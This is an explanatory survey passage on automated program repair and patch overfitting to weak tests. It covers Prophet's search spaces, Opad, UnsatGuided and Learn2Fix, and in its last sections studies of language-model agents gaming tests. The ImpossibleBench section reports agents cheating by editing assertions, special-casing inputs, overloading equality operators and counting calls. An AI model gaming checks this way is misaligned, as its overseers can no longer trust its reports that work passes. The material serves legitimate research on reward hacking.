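Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3 of them. In those 3 cases, the right repair was a deletion or had the same effect as one. GenProg and AE also found correct patches for one in nine of the defects they had passing patches for (2 of 18 for GenProg and 3 of 27 for AE).

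The comparison with GenProg's 18 defects is slightly uneven because Kali ran with the corrected harness, whereas GenProg's published runs used the faulty one and could stop at a patch that should have been rejected. With the corrected harness, some of those runs might have gone on to find a patch that really passed. Kali's 24 failures are still evidence that a small search space is not safe in itself.

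Restricting the search space to deletions made it much smaller but removed almost every correct repair, because most bugs need new or changed logic. It kept the patches that these test suites are worst at catching, those that delete functionality no test checks. The odds that a passing patch is correct depend on which passing patches remain, and the number of candidates is little guide to that.

Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as hints, not as repairs. Even wrong patches can be useful in this way. Of Kali's 24 wrong patches, 13 changed the same line of code as the developer's repair, and several deleted exactly the code that the developer had rewritten.

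ClearView, a tool for repairing running programs, did better with a much narrower search space built from more information. It learns conditions that hold in every normal run it observes. When a monitor detects a crash, an illegal jump or a write outside allotted memory, ClearView looks for a learned condition that the harmful input violated and tries patches that enforce it. In one evaluation, a team of attackers tried to exploit ten vulnerabilities in Firefox. ClearView blocked the attacks on nine, trying at most three candidate patches for each, and Qi and colleagues judge at least four of the nine patches correct. The patched browser also displayed 57 ordinary web pages properly.

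ClearView's task was easier than GenProg's. It had to keep the browser running under attack but did not have to produce the right output for a malicious page, so its results don't carry over to ordinary bugs. But the contrast with Kali suggests that restricting the search space helps more when the restriction comes from knowledge of how the program should behave.

### Enlarging the search spaces of SPR and Prophet

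GenProg's failure suggests giving a tool a richer search space that contains correct patches, and SPR and Prophet have such a space. Both start from a ranked list of suspect statements. A statement ranks higher if it runs in more failing tests and fewer passing ones, and if it runs later in the failing runs. The tools then apply a fixed set of transformations to the statements at the top of the list.

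Three of the transformations work on conditions. The tools can tighten an existing `if` by adding "and P" to its condition or loosen it by adding "or P", make a statement run only if P is true, or insert a conditional exit such as `if P return`. The others insert code that initialises memory, replace a variable, function or constant with another one from nearby, or copy a statement and replace one value in it.

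To save time, SPR and Prophet first leave the condition P abstract and check whether any sequence of true and false values for P would make the tests pass. They look for an actual condition only if such a sequence exists. Long and Rinard call the version with P still abstract a template, and one template can lead to many concrete patches.

In the baseline configuration, P can only compare an expression with a constant using `==` or `!=`, and the constant must be a value that the expression took during the failing tests. For the function f, whose failing test is f(1,2)=2, this allows `a == 1` and `b == 2` but not `a < b`, the condition that the correct repair needs.

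Long and Rinard enlarged this space in three ways:

- The tools considered the top 300 or 2,000 suspect statements instead of 200. Long and Rinard also tried 100.
- Conditions could use "less than" and "greater than" and compare two expressions with each other, which brings `a < b` within reach.
- Replacement values could be small expressions, such as the sum of two variables, instead of single variables or constants.

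The combinations make 16 configurations. For each one, they checked whether the space contained a correct patch for each of the 69 defects. For 24 defects, at least one did, and they ran both tools on those 24 in every configuration, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The 768 runs took more than 9,000 hours of computing.

Correct patches were very rare. Even the largest space had none for 45 of the 69 defects. For 15 of the other 24, no space held more than one correct patch, and no space held more than four for any defect. Patches that passed the tests were far more numerous, typically hundreds for each defect outside php.

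A larger space contained correct patches for more defects, but the tools found fewer correct patches in it. The table gives Prophet's results for all eight programs. "Blocked" means that the space contained a correct patch, but Prophet first found a wrong one that passed the tests. "Out of time" means that the space contained a correct patch, but Prophet found no passing patch in 12 hours.

| Prophet's search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Blocked | Out of time |
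|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 statements (baseline) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Baseline with richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Baseline with richer values | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, richer conditions and values | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Shrinking the space below the baseline also hurt, since the 100-statement version lost three correct patches. An intermediate size worked best, as it did for the synthesis grammars that Padhi and colleagues tested.

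The largest space contained correct patches for five defects that the baseline could not repair. Prophet found none of these patches, and it no longer repaired nine of the 15 defects that it had repaired in the baseline space. SPR also did worse, finding a correct patch first for 7 defects instead of 11.

### Blocked patches and lost time

Blocking and running out of time need different remedies, and individual defects show how each happens. The appendix to Long and Rinard's preprint gives the figures for every defect.

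For one php defect, Prophet found five passing patches in the baseline space, and the first was correct. With richer conditions it found 36, and the correct patch came second, behind a wrong one. A tool that returns the first passing patch would return that wrong patch. More computing time would not help, but a test that rejects it would.

The table's third row shows this effect on its own. At 200 statements, the richer conditions added no defects to the 19, because the repairs that needed them were for statements further down the list. The conditions added only wrong patches, and the number of blocked defects rose from four to eight.

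Another php defect had only one passing patch in the baseline space, the correct one, and Prophet found it after 10,954 templates. When Prophet considered 2,000 statements, the same patch was number 41,978 in its order. Prophet got through 33,781 templates in 12 hours and stopped without finding a patch. The tests were already strong enough for this defect, so adding more would not have helped, but a faster computer or a longer time limit would have.

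The two columns are not independent. A run that finds no passing patch can't be blocked, so a tight time limit hides some blocking. In one php defect, a wrong patch blocked the correct one in the baseline space, and in the largest space Prophet ran out of time before reaching either. With unlimited time, some of the seven defects in the last column would become correct repairs and others would become blocked. Unlike the blocking, the number of timeouts reflects the 12-hour limit and the computers of 2016 more than it reflects search spaces in general.

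Weak tests also waste time. A tool can drop a wrong candidate as soon as it fails a test, but it must run the entire suite on a wrong candidate that passes. Long and Rinard point out that a stronger suite would often reject such a patch after one test.

### The php interpreter and its 8,471 tests

Php gives some idea of the effect of a stronger oracle, because its suite has 8,471 tests, while those of the other seven programs have between 12 and 773. The table compares Prophet's results on the two groups. The row on random order uses the counting model and the figures in the appendix. It is the sum, over all defects, of the number of correct patches divided by the number of passing patches that Prophet found.

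| | php | The other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the baseline space | 13 | 6 |
| Passing patches found in the baseline space | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches among them | 18 | 7 |
| Correct patch found first, baseline space | 10 | 5 |
| Expected number found first if the order were random | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct patch found first, largest space | 4 | 2 |

In the baseline space, Prophet found about 22 passing patches per defect in php and about 285 per defect in the other programs. About 6% of the passing patches for php were correct, compared with fewer than 0.3% for the other programs. Picking a passing patch at random would have been a reasonable strategy for php, giving a correct result in half of the 13 cases, but it would rarely have worked for the other programs.

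Even with php's tests, Prophet did worse in a larger search space. The number of correct patches it found first fell from 10 to 4, mostly because it ran out of time. It timed out on no php defect in the baseline space and on five in the largest, while the number of blocked defects rose only from three to four. For three of those five, the only passing patch in the baseline space was the correct one. Blocking alone also reduced the number of correct patches found first. At 200 statements, richer conditions cut php's count from 10 to 7, and all three losses were caused by wrong patches that passed 8,471 tests.

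The comparison between php and the other programs is weaker evidence for the effect of a strong test suite than it looks, because php also differs from them in its size, its developers and its kinds of bug. Its defects also seem to suit these tools, since the baseline space had correct patches for 13 of its 31 defects and for only 6 of the other 38. The number of tests is also a crude measure of a suite's strength. The compiler fbc has about eight tests per thousand lines of code, as many as php, yet its one defect with a correct patch had 47 passing patches, and only two of these were correct. A cleaner experiment, which Long and Rinard did not run, would remove most of php's tests and run Prophet again on the same defects. They did change the search space while keeping the defects the same, so their finding that a larger space can lower the number of correct repairs is better supported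 than their explanation of why php did better.

Long and Rinard judged which patches were correct in both columns. They say the distinction was always clear, because the correct patches in the spaces were small and all matched the developers' patches. But the spaces had up to several million templates for a single defect, so a correct patch that works differently from the developer's would be easy to miss. The counts of correct patches could therefore be somewhat low, though hardly low enough to close a gap of two orders of magnitude.

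### What the order of candidates adds

In the baseline space, Prophet found a correct patch before any other passing patch in 15 cases, compared with about seven expected from a random order. The tests don't distinguish between passing patches, so the difference must come from the order in which Prophet tries them. SPR uses a handwritten order. It tries changes to existing conditions first, then new conditions around statements, and leaves most insertions and replacements for later. Prophet learned its order from past patches by human developers. It estimates the probability that a patch is correct from how the patch changes the code and how the values in the patch are used nearby.

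Ordering the candidate patches helped most where the tests were weak. For one libtiff defect, Prophet found 1,703 passing patches in the baseline space, only one of which was correct. Prophet ranked that patch first, while SPR ranked it third, behind two wrong ones. Outside php, Prophet found a correct patch first for five defects, where a random order would have done so for fewer than one on average.

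Putting likely patches first works much like a soft restriction. The tool excludes nothing, but it returns the first patch that passes and stops after 12 hours, so it will never return most of the lower-ranked patches. This ordering avoids the main drawback of a hard restriction, because a correct patch that looks unusual is still in the space and the tool can return it if nothing ranked above it passes.

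The benefit of Prophet's learned order shrank as the search space grew. For the programs other than php, the first correct template averaged about position 11,000 in Prophet's order in the baseline space and about 148,000 in the largest. In the largest space, SPR's simple rules found seven correct patches first, and Prophet's learned order found six.

Long and Rinard also calculated how many defects a developer would repair by reading up to the first ten passing patches for each defect and stopping at a correct one. With Prophet's baseline space, the developer would read 84 patches and correctly repair 16 of the 24 defects. If the patches were in random order, the developer would read about 125 and repair between 12 and 13 defects. With the largest space, Prophet's order would give only 8 repairs for 91 patches. Reading up to ten patches instead of one added only one repair in the baseline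 space, because most of the correct patches Prophet found were already ranked first. These figures assume that the developer always recognises a correct patch, which the earlier experiment on maintaining GenProg's patches gives some reason to doubt.

Any rule for ordering patches is itself a proxy for correctness, and it can favour a wrong patch that looks natural. *Ultra-Large Repair Search Space with Automatically Mined Templates* (Martinez and Monperrus, 2017) describes Cardumen, a Java repair tool designed to find as many passing patches as possible. Cardumen turns expressions from the program into templates by replacing the variables with blanks, then fills the blanks with variables available at the suspect line. One template with three blanks gave 196 candidates at a single line, because 14 variables fitted each of two blanks. Cardumen gives priority to variables that often appear together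 elsewhere in the program.

One of Cardumen's patches is for a routine that finds where a mathematical function crosses zero. The patch calls `solve(f, yMin, yMax)`, using a template that Cardumen built from the call `solve(f, min, max)`. The names suggest that the patch passes values of the function where the ends of an interval belong. If so, the patch is wrong, although it passes all the tests. Cardumen found 8,935 passing patches for 77 of 356 Java bugs, an average of 116 for each of the 77. For eight of those bugs, no earlier tool had found a passing patch. Martinez and Monperrus offer these results as a measure of how far the search space reaches. The results do not show how many of the 8,935 patches are correct.

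## Experiments that add tests to program repair

Researchers who already knew which of GenProg's patches were wrong wrote the extra tests for its rerun. Others have tried to strengthen the oracle without that knowledge, mostly by generating the new tests automatically.

### Two test suites for the same student programs

Smith and colleagues needed programs with two good, independent test suites, which real software rarely has. They took six assignments from an introductory C course, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting syllables. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written six to nine tests for each assignment, based on the written requirements. Smith and colleagues made a second suite of six to ten tests with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs that reach particular parts of a program. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added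 tests by hand until the suite covered every branch.

Students had submitted 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. The researchers ran GenProg and RSRepair 20 times on each version, using the instructor's tests and a different random seed each time. To see how much coverage mattered, they repeated this with random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the tests, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. They then ran every passing patch on the KLEE suite, which had not been used to generate the patches. They also ran AE, but only once per program because it makes no random choices.

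| Tool | Programs with a passing patch | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| RSRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

A patched program may fail a held-out test that the student's original program also failed, so the study also compared each program's held-out score before and after repair. RSRepair did more harm the more tests a program already passed, and often left it worse than before. GenProg's patches hardly improved the held-out score, even for the best programs. These results are discouraging for real software, which normally passes nearly all its tests when someone finds a bug.

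Both tools produced better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically clear but explained little of the variation between patches. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the KLEE tests for repair and the instructor's tests for scoring.

GenProg broke working cases in one student's median function while repairing it to pass the KLEE tests. The student's version failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg changed it to return the third number in nearly every case where the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests, med(2,0,1)=1, has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the median. The patched function passes all six tests but returns 8 for med(6,2,8) and 2 for med(8,6,2),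 where the student's version correctly returned 6. With the same tests and another random seed, GenProg produced a correct patch that returns the third number only when no other rule applies.

All the KLEE tests had correct expected outputs, since the instructor's solution supplied them. Their weakness was the choice of inputs. KLEE is designed to cover the branches of one correct program, and inputs that cover those branches don't necessarily distinguish a correct program from a slightly wrong one.

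Smith and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting without improving the tests. They trimmed GenProg's patches to the smallest change that still passed and gave the tools more code to copy from, but neither made a difference. They then combined three or more patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. This program did no better than a single patch except when RSRepair used the KLEE tests, and the gain there was negligible.

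Students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not the tests themselves, and their final programs also overfitted, often failing held-out tests. The tools' patches were not significantly worse than the students' programs. This is weak evidence that the tools match beginners, because the students' results varied widely, and it is not evidence about how the tools compare with professional programmers.

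### Fuzzed inputs and a check for crashes

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) uses the large C programs that GenProg's developers had collected. Its system, Opad, generates inputs by fuzzing, which randomly changes valid inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. Fuzzing produced as many as 31,904 new inputs for one bug.

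Nobody had worked out the correct outputs for these inputs, so Opad checks only that the program does not crash or misuse memory, for example by reading memory it has already released. These requirements should hold for any input. Opad also runs the memory checks on the developers' own tests.

Large programs have bugs besides the one under repair, so a correct patch may still crash on some fuzzed inputs. If Opad had rejected every patch that failed on any input, it would have thrown out correct patches for 53% of the bugs. Yang and colleagues assume that a correct patch should never make a program worse, so Opad rejects a patch only if the patched program fails on an input that the unrepaired program handled, or shows more memory errors than before.

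Opad removed 321 (75%) of the 427 wrong patches that four repair tools generated for 45 bugs in seven programs. But 248 of the 321 were patches for a single libtiff bug. The table shows the results with and without that bug.

| Tool | Wrong patches | Removed | Wrong patches without the libtiff bug | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg and AE | 120 | 49 | 111 | 40 |
| Kali | 17 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
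| SPR | 290 | 265 | 52 | 27 |
| All | 427 | 321 | 179 | 73 |

Without that bug, Opad removed 41% of the wrong patches. It removed the smallest share for GenProg, AE and Kali, probably because many of their patches delete a feature. The program then often runs without crashing, so a crash check accepts it.

Yang and colleagues wanted to find more correct repairs as well as remove wrong patches, so they connected Opad to SPR. Each time Opad rejected a candidate, SPR would try the next one. GenProg, AE and Kali had no further correct patches in their search spaces, so removing their wrong ones could not lead to new repairs. SPR's space held correct patches for 19 of the bugs, and SPR found 11 of them without Opad.

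With Opad, SPR repaired one more bug, also in libtiff. A condition in the image reader, `nstrips > 1`, should have been `nstrips > 2`. SPR's first 13 patches disabled the whole branch, including a clean-up routine for malformed images. Fuzzing produced malformed images, and on these the patched programs used a garbage value as an array index and crashed. Opad rejected all 13 patches, and SPR then reached the correct one.

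This result comes from the crash check alone, with which SPR made 12 correct repairs. With the memory checks also on, SPR made only 10, one fewer than without Opad. It failed to correctly repair the other nine of the 19 bugs for two reasons.

- For six bugs, SPR reached a wrong patch that Opad accepted. Opad had removed nothing for four of them. For the other two, it rejected two and five wrong patches and then accepted the next one, which was also wrong.
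- For three bugs, Opad rejected the correct patch. One of these is the libtiff bug with the 248 wrong patches. The unrepaired program stopped early on some inputs, while the correctly repaired one ran on until it hit an outdated assertion, a check that ends the program if it fails. Opad counted that as a new crash. The developers later fixed the assertion after Yang and colleagues reported it.

Opad can therefore remove most of the wrong patches and still add almost no repairs. The correct patch stays blocked until the oracle has rejected every wrong patch ahead of it, and the oracle must then accept the correct one. If the oracle rejects five of six wrong patches, the developer still gets a wrong patch, though a different one than if it had rejected none.

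### Tests recorded from the faulty program

A crash check accepts the `a == 1` patch for the function f, so a generated test needs an expected output to catch it. Some test generators get this output by running the current program and recording the result. This works well for checking that a later change doesn't break anything, but in program repair the current program is faulty, so the recorded output may be wrong.

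Yu distinguishes two ways a patch can overfit. It can be an incomplete fix, which repairs only some of the inputs the program got wrong, or it can break inputs the program got right, which Yu calls regression introduction. The `a == 1` patch does both, since it leaves f(3,7) wrong and makes f(1,0) return 2 instead of 1. Recorded tests have very different effects on these two problems.

| Input | Right answer | Expected output recorded from the faulty f | Output of the `a == 1` patch | Effect of the recorded test |
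|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Rejects the patch, accepts the correct repair |
| f(3,7) | 7 | 3 | 3 | Accepts the patch, rejects the correct repair |
| f(1,5) | 5 | 1 | 2 | Rejects both |

A test that records the faulty program's output catches errors introduced by a patch if that output was correct. If the output was wrong, only the wrong answer passes, so the test can't help complete the fix and may prevent the correct repair.

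Yu designed a method called UnsatGuided to keep the useful tests and drop the harmful ones. It works with Nopol, a Java tool that repairs `if` conditions and adds missing ones. Nopol turns the tests into a set of logical constraints on the condition and asks a solver for a condition that satisfies them all. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, provides the recorded tests. UnsatGuided goes through these steps:

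1. Run Nopol on the developers' tests for up to 40 minutes. If it finds no patch, stop.
2. Note how long Nopol took and which files its patch changes.
3. Run EvoSuite on the faulty version of those files, starting with the largest.
4. Add one of the generated tests to the suite and run Nopol again, allowing twice the time it took in step 1.
5. If Nopol finds a patch, keep the test and replace the old patch with the new one. If not, discard the test.
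6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with each remaining test and return the latest patch.

The method relies on step 5 to filter out harmful tests. A test that demands a wrong answer should contradict the developers' tests, so that no condition satisfies both and Nopol finds nothing. (Nopol may also find nothing because a good test slowed it down too much, and then the method loses that test.)

A function g should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. The programmer wrote the condition for adding 1 as `x > 0 && x < 5`, so g is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. The developers' tests are g(0)=−1, g(1)=2, g(7)=8 and g(10)=9. If the tool can build conditions only from x, whole numbers, `<`, `>` and `&&`, it may return `x > 0 && x < 10`, which repairs 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9.

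EvoSuite might now record g(8)=7, which is right. Adding this test forces the tool to find a new condition, `x > 0 && x < 8`, which is the correct repair. EvoSuite might also record g(5)=4, which is wrong. The developers' tests require the tool to add 1 for both 1 and 7, and any condition of this form that includes 1 and 7 must also include 5. No patch of this form can pass all the tests, so the method discards the g(5) test.

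This filter fails when the fix is incomplete. If the developers had tested g(6)=7 and g(8)=7 instead of g(7)=8 and g(10)=9, the tool might return `x > 0 && x < 7`, which still gets 7 wrong. This patch passes the recorded test for that input, g(7)=6, so the method keeps the test, which then rules out the correct repair.

The filter also depends on the search space being restricted to a few conditions. If the tool could use `!=`, it could satisfy g(5)=4 with `x > 0 && x < 8 && x != 5`, and the method would keep a harmful test.

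Yu ran UnsatGuided on 224 bugs from four Java projects in Defects4J. Nopol found a passing patch for 42 of them. EvoSuite usually ran with 30 random seeds for each bug, and Yu used the developers' corrected programs only to score the results. Of Nopol's original patches, 19 introduced errors and 13 were incomplete, including six that had both problems.

UnsatGuided reduced the errors introduced by 16 of the 19 patches, and for six bugs it removed them completely with every seed. It made them worse for two other bugs. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. The two patches that were already correct remained correct.

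One wrong patch became correct, which raised the number of correct patches from two to three. The developer's fix changed a condition from `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0`. Nopol first put the check `fa * fb < 0.0` around that condition, so the code inside could never run. With the recorded tests, it used `fa * fb != 0.0` instead, which has the same effect as the developer's fix. It found this patch with 21 of the 30 seeds. There may be other such cases, because Yu read only one changed patch per bug.

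The generated tests also exposed too few of the wrong patches. For 16 of the 42 patches, no generated test showed a problem, but Yu read those patches and found that 14 were wrong.

### The oracle problem

A machine can generate almost any number of test inputs, but each one also needs a correct output to check against. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Opad avoids it by checking only for failures that would be wrong in any program. UnsatGuided treats the faulty program's outputs as correct unless they conflict with the developers' tests. Neither has a source of correct outputs for the inputs that matter most, those on which the program is wrong.

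Useful inputs are also harder to generate than this suggests, because they have to reach the bug. Yang and colleagues manually checked their fuzzed inputs for any on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently in the code concerned, and found some for only nine of the 45 bugs. For one of the nine, 2,310 of 5,967 inputs showed a difference, so an oracle that knew the right outputs might have rejected more wrong patches. For the other 36 bugs, even a perfect oracle would not have helped. In Yu's experiment, EvoSuite generated hundreds or thousands of tests per bug, but only 17 of the 42 bugs had any tests with inputs that the program got wrong.

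The most obvious source of right answers is the person who reported the bug. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) presents Learn2Fix, which makes small changes to a single failing input, runs the faulty program on the results and asks that person whether each output shows the bug. For example, it might ask whether 3 is a wrong answer for f(3,7).

People will answer only a few such questions, so Learn2Fix tries to ask about inputs that are likely to fail. It learns a formula that is true of every input labelled as failing and of no input labelled as passing. For f, the ideal formula is `a < b`, since f is wrong exactly when the second number is larger. If the formula predicts that a new input will fail, Learn2Fix asks about it. Otherwise it makes 20 variants of the formula by adding one invented label at a time, and asks only if at least half predict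 a failure.

Böhme and colleagues tried this on 552 small programs from programming contests, with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 questions per program. With 30 questions, the median program's formula correctly labelled 84% of the benchmark's own tests, up from 75% with 10. GenProg then repaired each program twice, once using the labelled inputs as tests and once using the benchmark's handwritten training suite, and the researchers scored the patches on separate validation tests.

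| Tests that GenProg used | Validation tests that still failed, mean | Validation tests that still failed, median |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten suite | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 labelled inputs | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| 20 labelled inputs | 10.1% | 0% |
| 30 labelled inputs | 10.3% | 0% |

The drop from 14.9% to 10.3% is the reported 31% reduction. Part of it probably comes from the number of tests, since the handwritten suites had a median of only six. GenProg also repaired fewer programs as the number of labels grew. Only the programs it repaired could be scored, so the averages may look better partly because some hard programs dropped out.

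The experiment also used the corrected program in place of a human user, so the answers were always right and took no effort. The program gave the correct output for each input it labelled, as Böhme and colleagues assumed a person would. Repairing f requires knowing that f(3,7) should be 7, which a user who only says that 3 is wrong has not provided. Supplying the correct output is a reasonable request for a contest problem with numeric inputs and outputs, but it would be much harder for a PHP page or a damaged image.

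### Searching for patches and inputs together

For a security hole that crashes the program, a crash check is an oracle that covers much of what the developer wants, and often the only test available is the attack itself. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* describes FuzzRepair, a tool for such cases that alternates between two searches. One fuzzer changes patches and adds those that pass all the current tests to a pool. The other changes inputs to find any that crash a program with one of these patches. When an input crashes a patched program, FuzzRepair removes that patch from the pool and adds the input to the tests. The next round starts from the surviving patches.

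Opad, by contrast, generates all its inputs before it processes any patch. FuzzRepair can aim its inputs at the patches still in the pool, and it also uses the results to guide its search for new patches. It can check hundreds or thousands of patches per second because it leaves the compiled program as it is and interprets only the changed lines.

The paper's example is a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The faulty version computes the midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`, and the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store. One wrong patch always sets the midpoint to the position where the single test finds its value. On a shorter list, this patch reads past the end and crashes, so fuzzing can remove it. Another wrong patch immediately returns "found". It passes the test and never crashes, so no amount of fuzzing would remove it.

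The paper reports that FuzzRepair was more effective than GenProg and Prophet on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the added inputs, because FuzzRepair also tries patches much faster and uses a different search space.

### What happens when the search adapts

The student programs and contest problems are small enough to test thoroughly, unlike most software. Opad and UnsatGuided ran on real programs, but each led to only one additional correct repair, too few to estimate a rate.

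The repair tools are a bigger limitation than the programs. GenProg can rarely write a special case for a new test. SPR can write new conditions, but when Opad rejects a patch, SPR takes the next one from its list. Each rejection removes one wrong patch without making the tool more likely to produce patches that the check misses.

A language model in training adapts to the checks used to reward it. If the reward includes a crash check, the model may learn to catch every error and return a default value, which passes the check on any input. Opad's removal rate of 75%, or 41% without the libtiff bug, was measured on patches from tools that had no exposure to its checks. A model trained against those checks would probably produce more incorrect patches that pass them.

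Nopol comes closest to such a search because it builds each new condition to fit its tests. Two of its patches introduced more errors under UnsatGuided, which may be an early sign of the problem. Yu suggests that the additional tests happened to lead the solver to more convoluted conditions, which passed every test but failed on other inputs. The 2025 repeat of the two-suite experiment replaced the repair tools with language models, which can read a test and write code to fit it.

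## Experiments that change what a language-model agent can see or edit

Researchers can keep the language model fixed, vary the agent's access to the tests or its instructions about them, and count how often it passes with a wrong program.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, repeated the two-suite experiment of Smith and colleagues on 449 real issues from Python projects. (They first released the study in 2025.) A new issue seldom comes with a test for the requested change, so many repair systems have a model write one from the issue text. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in three steps:

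1. An existing tool, Agentless, writes a patch.
2. Another tool, e-Otter++, writes a test from the issue text and the old code.
3. If the patch fails the test, the model sees the test and the results of running it, and revises the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds.

Ahmed and colleagues then ran the developers' own tests, which the models had not seen. They counted a patch as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed any of the developers' tests.

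Without refinement, the third step, 229 of Claude's patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) were overfitted. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were overfitted. Refinement got another 22 of Claude's patches past the generated test, but 14 of them were overfitted, which raised Claude's overall rate to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 35.9%. Of the eight Claude patches in this group that were not overfitted, one had already passed the developers' tests before refinement, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five issues.

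For example, in one Django issue, the admin pages displayed a stored JSON value in Python's notation, with single quotes. The first patch failed the generated test, which contained one ordinary value. The refined patch converts the value to JSON and shows the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion fails. It passes the generated test but fails the developers' test, which also checks that the page displays a value that is not valid JSON.

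To keep the model from gaming the generated test, Ahmed and colleagues tried hiding the test during refinement. They then also hid the extra hints, such as which line was probably at fault, so that the model learned only whether it had passed.

| What the model saw while refining | Claude: new passing patches | Claude: overfitted | GPT-4o: new passing patches | GPT-4o: overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
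| Test and hints | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Hints and pass/fail result | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Pass/fail result only | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Hiding everything removed six of Claude's overfitted patches and two of its good ones. For GPT-4o, it removed two overfitted patches and four good ones, so it did more harm than good. These counts are small, and the study does not distinguish bad patches from bad generated tests, either of which can cause a patch to pass one suite and fail the other.

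Ahmed and colleagues also ran a limit study, in which the models refined their patches against the developers' tests for the requested change. Nobody has such tests for a new issue, so this measures the most that better tests could achieve in this setup. Of the patches that passed the developers' tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) broke older behaviour that the project's regression tests check. They put the gain in solved issues for Claude at only around 3%. For about half of the issues, the models never produced a patch that passed the developers' tests, so their ability limited the results more than the quality of the tests did. More recent models solve many more of these issues and might gain more or less from better tests.

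### Tests that no correct program can pass

Finding out whether a program that passes its tests is wrong takes a second test suite or a careful reader in an ordinary task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this difficulty by altering the tests so that a correct program fails them. It contains two versions each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

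In the one-off version, a language model changes the expected output of one test, for example from f(5,3)=5 to f(5,3)=6. In the conflicting version, the model keeps f(5,3)=5 and adds f(5,3)=6. The task description does not change in either version. The agent's instructions are to leave the tests alone and to stop if a test contradicts the description, so any pass breaks the instructions. The agent's cheating rate is the proportion of impossible tasks it passes. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

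They found four kinds of cheating:

- Editing the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed an assertion and added a comment explaining why the original was mistaken.
- Special-casing, in which the program recognises a test's input and returns the expected value. For f, the agent could add `if a == 5 and b == 3 return 6`.
- Overloading a comparison operator. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that counts as equal to any string, so two contradictory assertions both passed.
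- Recording extra state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time.

A plain special case can pass a one-off test but not a contradictory pair, because the same input would need two different answers.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in at least 14% of their cheats.

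Some passes on one-off tasks may come from misunderstanding. Tests in real projects often record decisions that an issue leaves out, and in one task Claude Opus 4.1 followed the altered test, citing backward compatibility. This still counts as cheating because the instructions give the description priority over the tests, but it is less serious than writing a class that equals every string.

### Hiding the tests and making them read-only

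Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on SWE-bench. When the tests were hidden, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. When the tests were read-only, performance on the ordinary tasks recovered and the agents could no longer pass by editing tests. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from special-casing or overloading operators, since they only need to read the tests to do either.

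The near-zero result for hidden tests follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that cannot see the test f(5,3)=6 has no reason to return 6. Hiding the tests has much less effect on ordinary tasks. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, most of the overfitted patches came from the first step, before the model had seen the generated test.

Test results returned between submissions also give an agent information. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with this feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Limiting an agent to one submission loses some correct repairs but avoids some wrong ones, much as Stroebl and colleagues found when they limited the number of attempts.

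### Telling the agent not to cheat

An instruction is a weaker restriction than an access limit because the agent can disobey it. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four forbade changes to the tests. The loosest told the model to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to fit the test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%, with no significant change in scores on the original problems.

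Part of the 92% comes from the loose prompt, which contains two requests that cannot both be met. Wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where the main results already used a strict prompt. A looser one raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks only from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

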